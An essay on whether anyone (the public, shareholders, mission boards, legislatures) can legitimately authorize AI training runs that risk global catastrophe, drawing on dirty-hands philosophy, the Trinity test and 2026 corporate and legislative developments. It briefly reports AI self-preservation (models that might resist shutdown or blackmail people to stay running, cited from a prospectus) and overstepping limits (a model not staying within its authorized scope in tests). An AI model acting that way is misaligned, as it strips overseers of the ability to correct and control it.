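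Even a well-informed public that approves of an act afterwards probably hasn't authorized it. Mokrosinska's essay uses the philosopher David Owen's distinction between justifying an act and vindicating it. To justify an act, someone has to be able to give reasons for it in advance. An act is vindicated if, despite its moral cost, there turns out to be no reason to regret it. Owen doesn't think vindication can justify an act retrospectively, and Mokrosinska concludes that a government can't claim authority for a necessary wrong on that basis. That seems right to me as a reading of authority. Citizens' later approval doesn't change the fact that a leader acted alone, but they can still decide not to punish him and help compensate the people he harmed.

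Approval afterwards is much less informative for catastrophic risks, because the public only gets to judge the gambles that went well. If a training run kills everyone, nobody is left to disapprove. If it ends in a lasting loss of human control, the survivors may be unable to punish anyone. If it succeeds, the public is alive and perhaps grateful for new medicines, and might be just as grateful whether the risk had been 0.1% or 10%. Sagar worries about hindsight even in ordinary cases, and cites Alexis de Tocqueville's warning that "many peoples cannot await the results of their errors without perishing".

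Reviewing decisions afterwards is still useful. If the public learns that a reckless run happened to end safely, it can forbid the next one, and executives who expect an inquiry may take more care. But in the worst case nobody would be left to hold an inquiry, so the threat of one adds nothing.

### Silence and secrecy

Thompson writes in his overview that a democratic leader with dirty hands acts with citizens' "implicit approval". He adds that if the leader's decision isn't democratically legitimate, we should treat it as an abuse of power rather than a moral dilemma. This distinction depends heavily on what counts as implicit approval, and writers on dirty hands disagree about how much secrecy is compatible with it.

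Bok would allow very little. On Nick's account, Maureen Ramsay thinks leaders who lie or keep secrets stop citizens from taking part in decisions and avoid answering to them. Martin Hollis thought voters license politicians to succeed, and that politicians can succeed only if they work "partly beyond our ken and our control". The political theorist Richard Bellamy says a democratic leader may have dirty hands but must wear "clean gloves", which means doing the dirty thing while appearing not to. He thinks we already tolerate spying on those terms. Steven Lukes, writing about torture, suggested that in such cases perhaps we "democratically endorse being non-democratic". Glen Newey went further and argued that citizens can have a legitimate expectation that politicians will lie to them.

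David Archard, who accused the public of collective bad faith, worries that politicians get used to not explaining themselves and citizens get used to not asking. But his *Dirty Hands and the Complicity of the Democratic Public* (2013) treats secrecy and authorization as separate questions. The distinction is useful because a public can knowingly authorize spies whose operations it never hears about.

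Mokrosinska (2018), in *Why states have no right to privacy*, defends secrecy on different grounds. She denies that governments have a right to privacy against their citizens, because governments have to answer to them. But she thinks that a democratic state's right to rule includes a right to keep some secrets, and that this right doesn't depend on the merits of each decision. Her argument doesn't apply to an AI company, which has no right to rule anybody.

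The permissive writers have a good point about spies. Most adults know roughly what secret services do and could vote for a party that promised to close them, so it is some sign of approval if they don't. Anyone who follows the news may also have heard AI executives talk about extinction, which gives companies some grounds to say that the public knows. But no election so far has offered voters a clear chance to stop the next training run, and we can't treat people's silence as approval when they have no way to refuse. It is also easier to believe that citizens would rather not hear about a prisoner's torture than that they would rather not hear about a danger to their own children.

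### Does using AI count as consent?

Another argument is that people show their approval by what they do. ChatGPT had about 100 million users two months after its launch, and nobody forced them to sign up, so the public has supposedly consented to what AI companies are doing.

Using a product is evidence that people want it, but someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe hasn't agreed to the company's next training run. She may never have heard of that run, and it might produce something far more dangerous than the model she is using. She may also have little choice about using the chatbot, if her employer expects her to or her competitors already do. Canceling her account would leave her in as much danger as before, whereas a taxi passenger who tells the driver not to cross a dangerous bridge avoids the danger. Users also can't consent on behalf of people who have never used a chatbot and would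 die in the same catastrophe.

The Truthdig opinion piece *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* complains that OpenAI and Anthropic never asked the public whether it wanted their chatbots. Companies rarely ask before launching a product, and usually nobody minds. The complaint is more serious when a company says that later versions of its product might kill the people who use it.

### The Trinity test

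People have risked everyone's life on a technical judgment before. In July 1945 the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, set off the first nuclear explosion in the Trinity test. Some of its physicists had worried that the explosion might start a chain reaction that would ignite the atmosphere and end life on earth. Häggström recounts that they generally thought it wouldn't, but the stakes were so high that three of them examined the question more closely. They found ignition very unlikely, but ended their report with a warning that the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis, which "makes further work on the subject highly desirable". The report is dated 1946, so they still wanted more work done a year after the test had gone off safely. We now know that the atmosphere couldn't have ignited.

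The scientists who worked on the problem knew about the danger to the atmosphere. Congress paid for the bomb, but the War Department told only a few congressional leaders what the money was for, and most members voted for it without knowing. Even those leaders can't have approved the risk to the atmosphere unless somebody told them about it. Neither the American public nor the people of other countries, who would have died too, knew about the danger.

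Mokrosinska cites the writer Gabriel Schoenfeld, who defends the project's secrecy by calling self-preservation "the most fundamental business of democratic governance". On his view, the benefits of protecting American democracy made up for the harm that secrecy did to it. This is a reasonable argument for hiding the bomb from Germany and Japan, but a much odder one for hiding a possible end of the world, since the government would be appealing to people's survival as a reason not to tell them about a threat to it. Officials couldn't have warned the public about the risk to the atmosphere without revealing the bomb, but they could have told the congressional leaders who already knew about the bomb, and let them say no.

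Few people now regret the ignition risk, because it turned out not to exist. Even if Walzer is right that a lucky outcome can't make a gamble innocent, that doesn't settle whether the people in charge were right to take it. That depends a lot on how small they reasonably believed the chance of ignition was. Physicists who had done the calculations called it "very unlikely", which is much more reassuring than the 10% chance of catastrophe that some people inside AI companies now give.

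Häggström compares the physicists' warning with one OpenAI published in 2023, when it released GPT-4. The company wrote that the model was probably not yet capable of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, but that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". OpenAI was more open than the Manhattan Project, since anyone could read its warning. But it was already releasing the model, so readers couldn't refuse the risk.

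## Can shareholders or a company's board authorize the risk?

Unlike the public, people inside OpenAI could have stopped the release of GPT-4. American company law leaves such decisions to a board of directors and lets shareholders choose the board. If anyone can approve a dangerous training run on a company's behalf, it should be the board or the shareholders.

### What shareholders can vote on

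Shareholders own a company but don't run it. They elect and remove directors, vote on mergers, and can sue directors who neglect their duties. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an account of its own governance, Anthropic stresses that only shareholders have the right to elect, remove or sue directors. At a listed company's annual meeting, a shareholder could propose cancelling a training run, but votes on such proposals are usually advisory, so the board may ignore even a large majority.

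Investors have used advisory votes to raise worries about AI. In December 2023, about 21% of the votes at Microsoft went to a proposal from the investment firm Arjuna Capital for a report on misinformation spread by generative AI. In February 2024, about 37% of the votes at Apple went to a request from the AFL-CIO, the American union federation, for a report on how the company uses AI. Those are respectable results for shareholder proposals, but neither proposal was about catastrophe, and winning would only have produced a report.

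Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. Their directors have to weigh shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. They can turn down a profitable release because it is dangerous, without having to argue that caution will be more profitable in the long run.

But Delaware's statute, which covers both companies, gives outsiders no way to enforce the purpose. Only shareholders can sue over how directors strike the balance, and in a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The directors are supposed to consider the farmer in Kenya, but she can't sue if they don't. Owners can also give up benefit corporation status, as Elon Musk's xAI did in 2024, according to a 2025 CNBC report.

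### Who controls the companies

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Seven co-founders jointly hold a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters however many other shares the company sells. Even if every other shareholder voted to halt training, the founders could defeat the proposal.

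The founders decide how to use that share by a majority among themselves, so four people are enough, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Anthropic warned buyers that they couldn't change the result "regardless of how they vote". Buyers' votes would be decisive only if the founders failed to reach a majority, because the founders' votes would then generally follow the split among Class A holders. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day period begins, after which the company takes the share back without payment.

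The earlier shareholders had some say in this. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company asked them to approve the founders' special share. But that vote was about who would make future decisions, and shareholders could not learn from it how dangerous those decisions might be.

A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The founders' share therefore doesn't control most of the board. The trustees have no financial interest in the company.

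OpenAI is still private. It sent regulators a confidential draft prospectus in June 2026, but SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date* cites reports that it probably won't list before 2027. Microsoft held about 27% of the company after a restructuring in October 2025, but the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director. The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee that can veto safety-related decisions (Gioino 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

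Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, have no comparable body. Their founders hold shares with ten votes each, which give Mark Zuckerberg a majority of the votes at Meta and Larry Page and Sergey Brin a small joint majority at Alphabet. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which went public in June and which Musk controls. Outside shareholders can't replace the board of any of these five companies unless the people who control the company agree.

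### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News. The dangers Anthropic listed include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports for Fortune in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. CBS News reports a warning that models could resist shutdown and might blackmail people to stay in operation. Anthropic also told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it can't guarantee its safeguards will be adequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

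This is more than Congress knew about the Trinity test. But companies write these sections to warn investors about losses and to protect themselves if investors later sue. Anthropic described an AI disaster partly as a business problem, saying that a serious incident at any developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. Mowshowitz complains that the company mentioned extinction only briefly and played down the danger and what it would give up for safety.

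An investor who read the prospectus knew that the danger existed. To decide whether to accept it, she would also need to know roughly how large the company thought it was. Dario Amodei's 25% estimate was more than a year old and covered AI in general rather than Anthropic's next model. Some investors won't have read anything. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic could join the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days. Funds that track the index would then buy the shares, and people whose pensions are in those funds would become part-owners of the company without deciding to.

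### What investors can accept

Suppose the company in the invented case is listed and asks its shareholders to approve the training run, which has a 1% chance of causing a global catastrophe. One shareholder bought 100 shares at $83, Anthropic's offer price, so she has $8,300 at stake. A 1% chance of losing it all is an expected loss of $83. She breaks even on average if a successful run raises the share price by just over 1%. That is a small rise compared with the first day of trading in Anthropic's shares, which opened 34% above the offer price.

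That calculation leaves out her own death. Even if she considers it and still votes yes, she can't waive the farmer's complaint. Unlike the farmer, she gets a share of the profits if all goes well, and company law limits her financial loss to the price of her shares. These terms are reasonable for building a railway because creditors and neighbours can still claim against the company afterwards, but nobody could do so after the worst outcome here.

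A shareholder who objects can sell her shares, but like canceling a chatbot account, that wouldn't make her any safer. If she stays and votes no at a company like Anthropic, the founders can outvote her. Shareholders therefore fail the tests about speaking for the people at risk, being able to refuse, and answering for the result. At best, they partly pass the test about knowledge.

Shareholders can authorize caution, though. Anthropic warned buyers that its public purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities even if that hurt the value of their shares, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. They bought anyway, and the money was theirs to risk. A board that cancels a dangerous run and loses a lot of money can say that its shareholders agreed to that possibility, but they can't give it comparable permission to go ahead with the run.

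### Who decided in 2026

Shareholders did not make the most important safety decisions of 2026. In February Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for the precautions it must take before building or releasing more dangerous models. In the old version, the company pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, which makes the race argument company policy.

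Under the version of the policy that Anthropic published in 2024, the board had to consult the trust before approving changes, but the trust could not veto them. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston notes that directors appointed by the trust became a majority of the board only in April, seven weeks after the new policy took effect. The trust had therefore not yet taken up its main power when the company dropped a promise that outsiders had relied on.

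On 1 September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, the highest on its own scale of risk. Two days later it started releasing Astra to selected customers, but limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI explained its reasoning in *Path to Astra* (2026). Under the 2025 version of the rules behind the scale, an internal safety group advises the chief executive, who makes the final decision or designates someone else to make it. The Foundation's committee could have vetoed the release but did not.

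With those restrictions, the release may have been sensible. A model that is very good at breaking into computers can't necessarily kill everybody, and companies can use it to find and fix their own security weaknesses. But the company that stood to profit from Astra rated the danger, designed the restrictions and judged them good enough.

Later that month OpenAI made the opposite choice. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) describes how it dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in tests. This is good evidence that a developer can refuse even in a race, but weaker evidence that anyone else can make it refuse. The public learned about the decision from a newspaper, and OpenAI could reverse it the same way it made it.

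On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to pace the training and release of its models, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe, and said the company wouldn't bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The founders' voting control makes this promise easier to believe, because impatient investors can't vote him out. But that control also means that nobody outside can hold him to the promise, and Anthropic withdrew a similar one in February.

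### A board with a public mission

Anthropic's argument for its trust starts with the general public, which never agreed to the costs that companies impose on it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain over such costs, but the public can't, and Anthropic thinks AI might impose unusually large ones, including "fundamental threats to humanity". Ordinary directors have reasons to put shareholders first, because shareholders elect them, can remove them and often pay them in shares. So Anthropic created a different sort of shareholder, a trust with no money at stake, to choose most of the directors and make them take everyone else into account.

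This argument is better than it may seem. Hardly anyone is better placed than a director to understand the danger and refuse it. She can see confidential test results, question the engineers, and act within days, whereas a legislature might take years. If she owes her seat to people who don't profit from the run, she has much less reason to approve it than an ordinary director. A disinterested expert who can see the evidence may protect the farmer in Kenya better than a poorly informed electorate on another continent.

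But the farmer had no part in choosing her. Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search, and trustees elect their successors. Paul Christiano was one of the five, long before he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, so two of the leading developers have turned to the same small circle of experts to look after humanity's interests. They may well have chosen good people, but the trust got its authority from the company it is supposed to check.

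Anthropic's trustees answer to the public less than the unelected judges and central bankers to whom most democracies give power, and whose decisions few people think are illegitimate for that reason. Elected politicians usually appoint those officials, and a legislature can change their powers, so citizens can remove or limit them, though slowly and indirectly. The public has no such way to remove or limit Anthropic's trustees. Whether people can have a guardian they never chose is a broader question about trusteeship, but by Thompson's standard nobody outside the company lent the trust any power.

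Shareholders can overrule the trust. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a "failsafe" that protects shareholders' interests by letting a large enough majority of them change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 prospectus to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, considers this a strength. He and Idan Reiter studied the three companies that have let a mission's guardians override investors, which are Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the board refused to renew the Israeli licensee's licence. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and a year later Unilever overrode the board and gave the licensee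 the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel.

OpenAI's board had formal control when it fired Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board had to take Altman back. The directors who had been most worried about safety lost their seats. Fried told Gioino that the directors "achieved the exact opposite of their mission". He prefers Anthropic's structure because he thinks trustees who know that investors can remove them will push for safety but "can't go too far".

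Three companies are a small sample, and Fried is mainly concerned with what makes a structure workable for investors. Still, his findings suggest that such boards are poorly placed to authorize catastrophic risk. The directors in 2023 had the legal power to say no, but the employees were able to make them reverse their decision. A board that can refuse only until refusing becomes expensive doesn't really pass the test about refusing, and refusing a catastrophic risk is likely to be very expensive.

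The guardians may also be too close to the managers they supervise. Fried points out that Altman chose OpenAI's current board and that nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on it, so the committee with the veto is largely reviewing its own colleagues. At Anthropic, the trustees don't approve training runs. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the prospectus gives them no authority over strategy or daily management. Anthropic's board has its own safety and risk committee, as the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 also envisages. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names the committee's two members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official.

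So a mission-bound board is well informed about the risk and has some power to refuse it. But it tries to speak for the people at risk although they haven't asked it to, and it answers to shareholders, founders and a trust. Outsiders can still sue. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) mentions a lawsuit by advocacy groups alleging that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Such a lawsuit might force companies to be more careful, but it wouldn't authorize the risk.

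### Does a board vote settle who is responsible?

Suppose the board approves the run anyway, and it ends in a disaster that some people survive. The chief executive says the board approved it. The directors say they relied on the engineers' estimates, and the engineers say they gave estimates but didn't make the decision. The trustees say they only choose directors, and the shareholders say the founders outvoted them. Each of these statements could be true.

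Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about government officials, summarized in an anonymous student's notes archived as Wikisum's *Thompson*. He rejected blaming whoever stands highest in the chain of authority, because leaders control their subordinates imperfectly, and a president who accepts "full responsibility" often does so because it cuts short the search for the people at fault. Thompson also rejected blaming the whole organization equally, because that treats people who protested the same as those who pushed the plan through.

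Thompson instead asked what each person did and knew. On this approach, the engineers aren't excused just because the decision wasn't theirs, since an adviser's responsibility grows with her influence. If the board approved the run because an engineer put the risk at 1%, and she had privately thought it was 5%, she bears a great deal of responsibility. A director can't plead ignorance if she avoided finding out. The founders and trustees helped choose the people who decided, so their responsibility depends partly on what they knew about those people.

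Thompson's test, that people cause an outcome if it wouldn't have happened without them, fits voting badly. If a board of seven approves the run by 4–3, each yes vote was necessary, so by this test all four directors are responsible. If it approves by 6–1, the run would have gone ahead even if any one of the six had voted no, so none of them caused it. A nearly unanimous board would then be less responsible than a divided one, which can't be right. The student who wrote the notes saw this problem. A better test would hold everyone responsible who knowingly helped to make up the majority, whether or not their own vote was needed.

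Thompson thought the excuse that somebody else would have done it can work only if the other person would have done something worse. His example was Kurt Gerstein, an SS officer who stayed in his post to keep a crueller man from taking it. Developers who make the race argument sound like Gerstein, but joining a race doesn't remove a rival from it, whereas only one man could hold his post. A director's position is more like his. If she thinks the company is reckless but stays because her replacement would approve anything, she is keeping someone worse out. Her excuse depends on how she uses her seat, and it gets weaker each time she votes yes.

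## Can a national legislature authorize it?

Citizens can vote out their representatives but not a company's directors, so an elected legislature comes closer than any board to what Thompson describes. Its members hold power that citizens lent them, they argue in public, and anyone can look up how they voted. We already accept that legislatures can approve acts that will certainly kill people. When Congress votes for a war, most of us think the country has gone to war, and that the president isn't the only one to blame if the war was a mistake.

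A legislature can also address Thompson's worry that nobody can judge a decision whose reasons are secret. In the invented case, outsiders can't check the company's estimates of its own risk and its rival's. A committee of Congress could order both companies to hand over their test results, question their engineers under oath and publish what it learned. Congress could then pass a law binding both companies, so that neither had to go ahead just to keep the other from doing so, although the law wouldn't reach a rival in China. Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and seem eager to investigate technology companies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) quotes Senator Ed Markey joking about how many subpoenas there would be.

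### Has any legislature said yes?

A town council can deal with a fireworks display in four ways. It can vote to allow the display, require the organizers to keep a fire engine nearby, pay for the fireworks, or never discuss the matter. Only the vote to allow the display clearly authorizes the danger that a rocket will burn down a house. American legislatures have so far dealt with catastrophic AI risk in the other three ways.

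Three states have imposed conditions. California passed the first law, SB 53, in September 2025. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), it requires the most advanced developers to publish their safety frameworks, share their assessments of catastrophic risk with the state, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 impose similar duties from January 2027. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, notes that Illinois will also make developers with revenue above $500 million pay for a yearly independent audit from 2028. Fines there run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so a fine is at most 0.6% of a covered company's yearly revenue.

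None of the three state laws sets a level of risk that a company may take. SB 53, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the definitions in the other two states virtually identical. A cyberattack that seriously injures 51 people therefore belongs to the same category as human extinction. That is fine for deciding which dangers companies must plan for, but lawmakers have specified only how bad an outcome must be to count and, apart from the word "material", not how likely it may be.

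Companies set their own thresholds for catastrophic risk. As Davis Polk explains, developers in California and New York have to publish their approach to setting them. The duty to publish wouldn't stop a company from choosing a reckless threshold, although the public reaction might. Illinois's auditors will check whether a company keeps its commitments, which is useful if those commitments are adequate.

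New York came closer to setting a limit. The RAISE Act as first signed prohibited developers from deploying a model if that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to JD Supra. Banning unreasonable risks implies that reasonable ones are acceptable, so the ban would also have been a vague kind of permission. But Governor Kathy Hochul had made her approval conditional on amendments that brought the law closer to California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes the final version, which relies mainly on disclosure. In 2024, California's legislature had passed a stricter bill than SB 53, but the governor vetoed it.

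The best case for saying that a legislature has already authorized the risk is probably that setting conditions on an activity implies permitting it. California's legislators defined catastrophic risk, so they knew that companies might be creating one, and they chose to regulate it when they could have tried to forbid it. Similarly, a council that requires a fire engine at every fireworks display expects displays to take place. But the council knows roughly how often rockets go astray, whereas the wording of SB 53 would fit a 0.01% chance of extinction as well as a 10% one. The votes also suggest that legislators didn't think they were approving anything so grave. The blog anintent reports that the Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 to 0, which is a believable majority for making rich companies hire auditors but would be a very strange one for letting them risk everyone's death.

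### What Congress might approve

Congress hasn't passed any comparable law. The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the largest developers would have to hire a licensed private organization to judge whether their precautions are adequate. The precautions would count as adequate if the model's "anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk".

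If Congress enacted that standard, it would at least have approved something, but the permitted risk would rise with the expected benefits, without limit. Suppose a developer expects its model to save 100 million lives through new medicines. If we count only lives, that benefit outweighs any chance below 1.25% of killing all eight billion of us. The company in the invented case, with its 1% estimate, would pass. A company that expected to save 400 million lives could accept a chance of nearly 5%. Developers tend to have high hopes for their products, and the optimism that made a company reckless could also help it meet the standard.

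A cost-benefit test works better for ordinary dangers than for extinction. If a new drug harms a few patients, others can still benefit, and the maker can withdraw it. If an AI model kills everyone, no one is left to benefit. A voter might therefore reasonably accept the test for a model that could cause 50 deaths but reject it for one that could cause eight billion. The bill would treat both as catastrophic risks. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that posed an "imminent" catastrophic risk, but Congress would not make that decision.

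As of September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no action on the bill beyond its referral to two House committees in July. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would include audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors. She published an outline on 19 November but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The current Congress ends in early January, and any bills not enacted by then will expire.

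Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to refuse authorization. According to a summary from Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their bill would ban AI systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. When the sponsors announced the bill in September, it was unclear how much support it would get, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

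### Money and silence

Governments help AI companies in ways that don't involve approving their risks. In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. On 1 December 2026 Congress passed a law that shortens environmental reviews and makes it harder for the federal government to revoke permits (Greenberg Traurig, *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill*, 2026). The law covers infrastructure in general, presumably including some of the data centers where companies train their models.

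Members of Congress know more about the danger of AI than most of the members who funded the atomic bomb knew about the bomb, because AI executives talk publicly about extinction. But a member who votes for faster permits is also voting on bridges and power lines, and she isn't deciding how careful an AI company must be inside its data center. If she knows her vote helps AI companies, she is better described as complicit, in Kirby's sense, than as having authorized the risk.

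Congress's silence is harder to interpret. Silence can mean agreement, as when the chair of a meeting asks whether anyone objects and nobody does. Their silence counts because they heard the question, could easily have spoken, and knew how everyone would take it if they didn't. But members of Congress have never faced a vote on whether a company may run a 1% risk of catastrophe, and when a bill dies in committee, most of them may never have read it.

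Congress has even declined to stop states from regulating AI. Broadband Breakfast reports that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to override state laws through an executive order, not an act of Congress.

A company that is legally free to carry out a training run isn't therefore acting on the public's behalf. Similarly, if your neighbour paints her house purple and no law prevents it, she isn't acting for the council. As a statement of law, it is mostly correct that whatever isn't forbidden is allowed, and a company that breaks no law won't be prosecuted for its training run. A senator who understood the danger and chose to avoid the subject may still be to blame, but she hasn't given the company permission.

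Legislators could make their own inaction count as a refusal. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new AI data centers. Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes the bill's text, under which only a later law that "expressly terminates the moratorium" can lift it. If Congress applied that rule to dangerous training runs, a company that wanted to go ahead would need a majority to vote expressly to allow it. That would be much closer to authorization than anything in force now.

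### Were voters asked?

Häggström wanted elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. The American midterms of November 2026 partly met the first condition. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters in an NBC News exit poll called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor. Other accounts of the poll describe the subject as "AI and data centers". Lau and colleagues conclude that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy.

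But it is unclear whether they gave one about catastrophe. In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, survey researchers count 41 ballot measures that limited data centers, and 40 passed, including an outright ban on building them in Ohio. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) points out that most voters had no such measure on their ballots. In August, the same survey researchers asked a nationally representative sample of 1,000 adults about data centers in their communities, and 65% were opposed. Asked why in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and the companies behind it.

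Those voters were mostly rejecting data centers, and a ban in Ohio doesn't stop a training run in another state. Someone who voted for the ban because of her water bill, or against it because she wanted the construction jobs, hasn't said whether she would accept a 1% chance of human extinction.

Both sides of the AI regulation debate spent money on the campaign. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards. These early sums don't cover the whole campaign. Nazzaro and Frazin report that voters rejected industry-backed candidates, so money evidently didn't decide the result. It is still odd for companies to pay for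 so much of a debate about whether companies may endanger the public. We would be uneasy if a surgeon paid for the leaflets about the risks of his operation, even if they were accurate.

Pollsters can ask about advanced AI more directly. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI. Of these, 64% thought nobody should develop it, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable, and about 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. The sponsor isn't neutral, and "until it is proven safe" is easy to agree with because it doesn't mention what people might lose by waiting. The Pew Research Center asked a less loaded question and got a milder answer. In 2026, according to Pew figures quoted in Truthdig, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of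 AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned.

These surveys don't show that people accept the risk. Someone who wants superhuman AI only after developers have proven it safe hasn't agreed to a 1% chance of disaster. But Truthdig goes too far in inferring that the public would probably end the whole enterprise if it could vote on it, since people can worry about a technology and still want to keep it. A better survey question would state the chance of disaster, the expected benefits and what a rival would probably do, and then ask whether the company should go ahead. Even if most people told a pollster yes, their answers wouldn't bind anyone.

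### Can an election settle one question?

A more general objection to Häggström's demand is that elections almost never settle single issues. People can't vote for a party's AI policy and against its tax policy. Among opponents of data centers in the August survey, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House and 25% for the Republican, although the Democrats had emphasized the issue much more.

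Political scientists illustrate this with the Ostrogorski paradox. Suppose five voters choose between a Fast party and a Slow party, which disagree about AI, taxes and health care. Each voter picks the party she agrees with on most issues.

| Voter | AI | Taxes | Health care | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Fast | Fast | Slow | Fast |
| Ben | Fast | Slow | Fast | Fast |
| Carla | Slow | Fast | Fast | Fast |
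| Dev | Slow | Slow | Slow | Slow |
| Ella | Slow | Slow | Slow | Slow |

The Fast party wins by three votes to two, but on each issue (AI, taxes and health care), three of the five voters prefer the Slow party's policy. The winner can claim a mandate for a set of policies even when most voters reject every one of them.

If this objection were decisive, it would apply to almost every law, since hardly any law has been the subject of its own election. We don't conclude from this that citizens never authorized their speed limits. In a representative democracy, voters choose people to make decisions for them. Thompson's account seems to require only that, plus enough openness for citizens to judge the results.

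Häggström's demand seems too strong for speed limits but more reasonable for catastrophic risk. Voters can reverse a bad speed limit at a later election, but not an extinction, so they need to have their say before the decision. That probably doesn't require an election on this issue alone. If candidates had to say before the election how much risk they would allow, and the winners then voted openly on a limit, it would be hard for citizens to say that nobody had asked them. In 2026 hardly any voters could have said what limit their representative supported.

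### Congress and the four tests

Members of Congress don't know enough about AI at present. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, quotes him as saying that Congress is "way behind where it should be" in understanding AI. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment to advise it until it stopped funding the office in 1995. In November 2026 more than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. That is a start, but members will still depend heavily on what companies tell them.

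Legislators can decide how much risk is acceptable without knowing how to measure it. Whether a given training run has a 1% or a 5% chance of disaster is a technical question, and most legislators couldn't answer it. But engineers have no special authority to decide whether 1% is too much. A legislature can prohibit any run with a risk above one in a million and leave experts to work out which runs meet that limit. The state laws instead let the companies decide how much risk is acceptable, which is the part of the decision a legislature is best placed to make.

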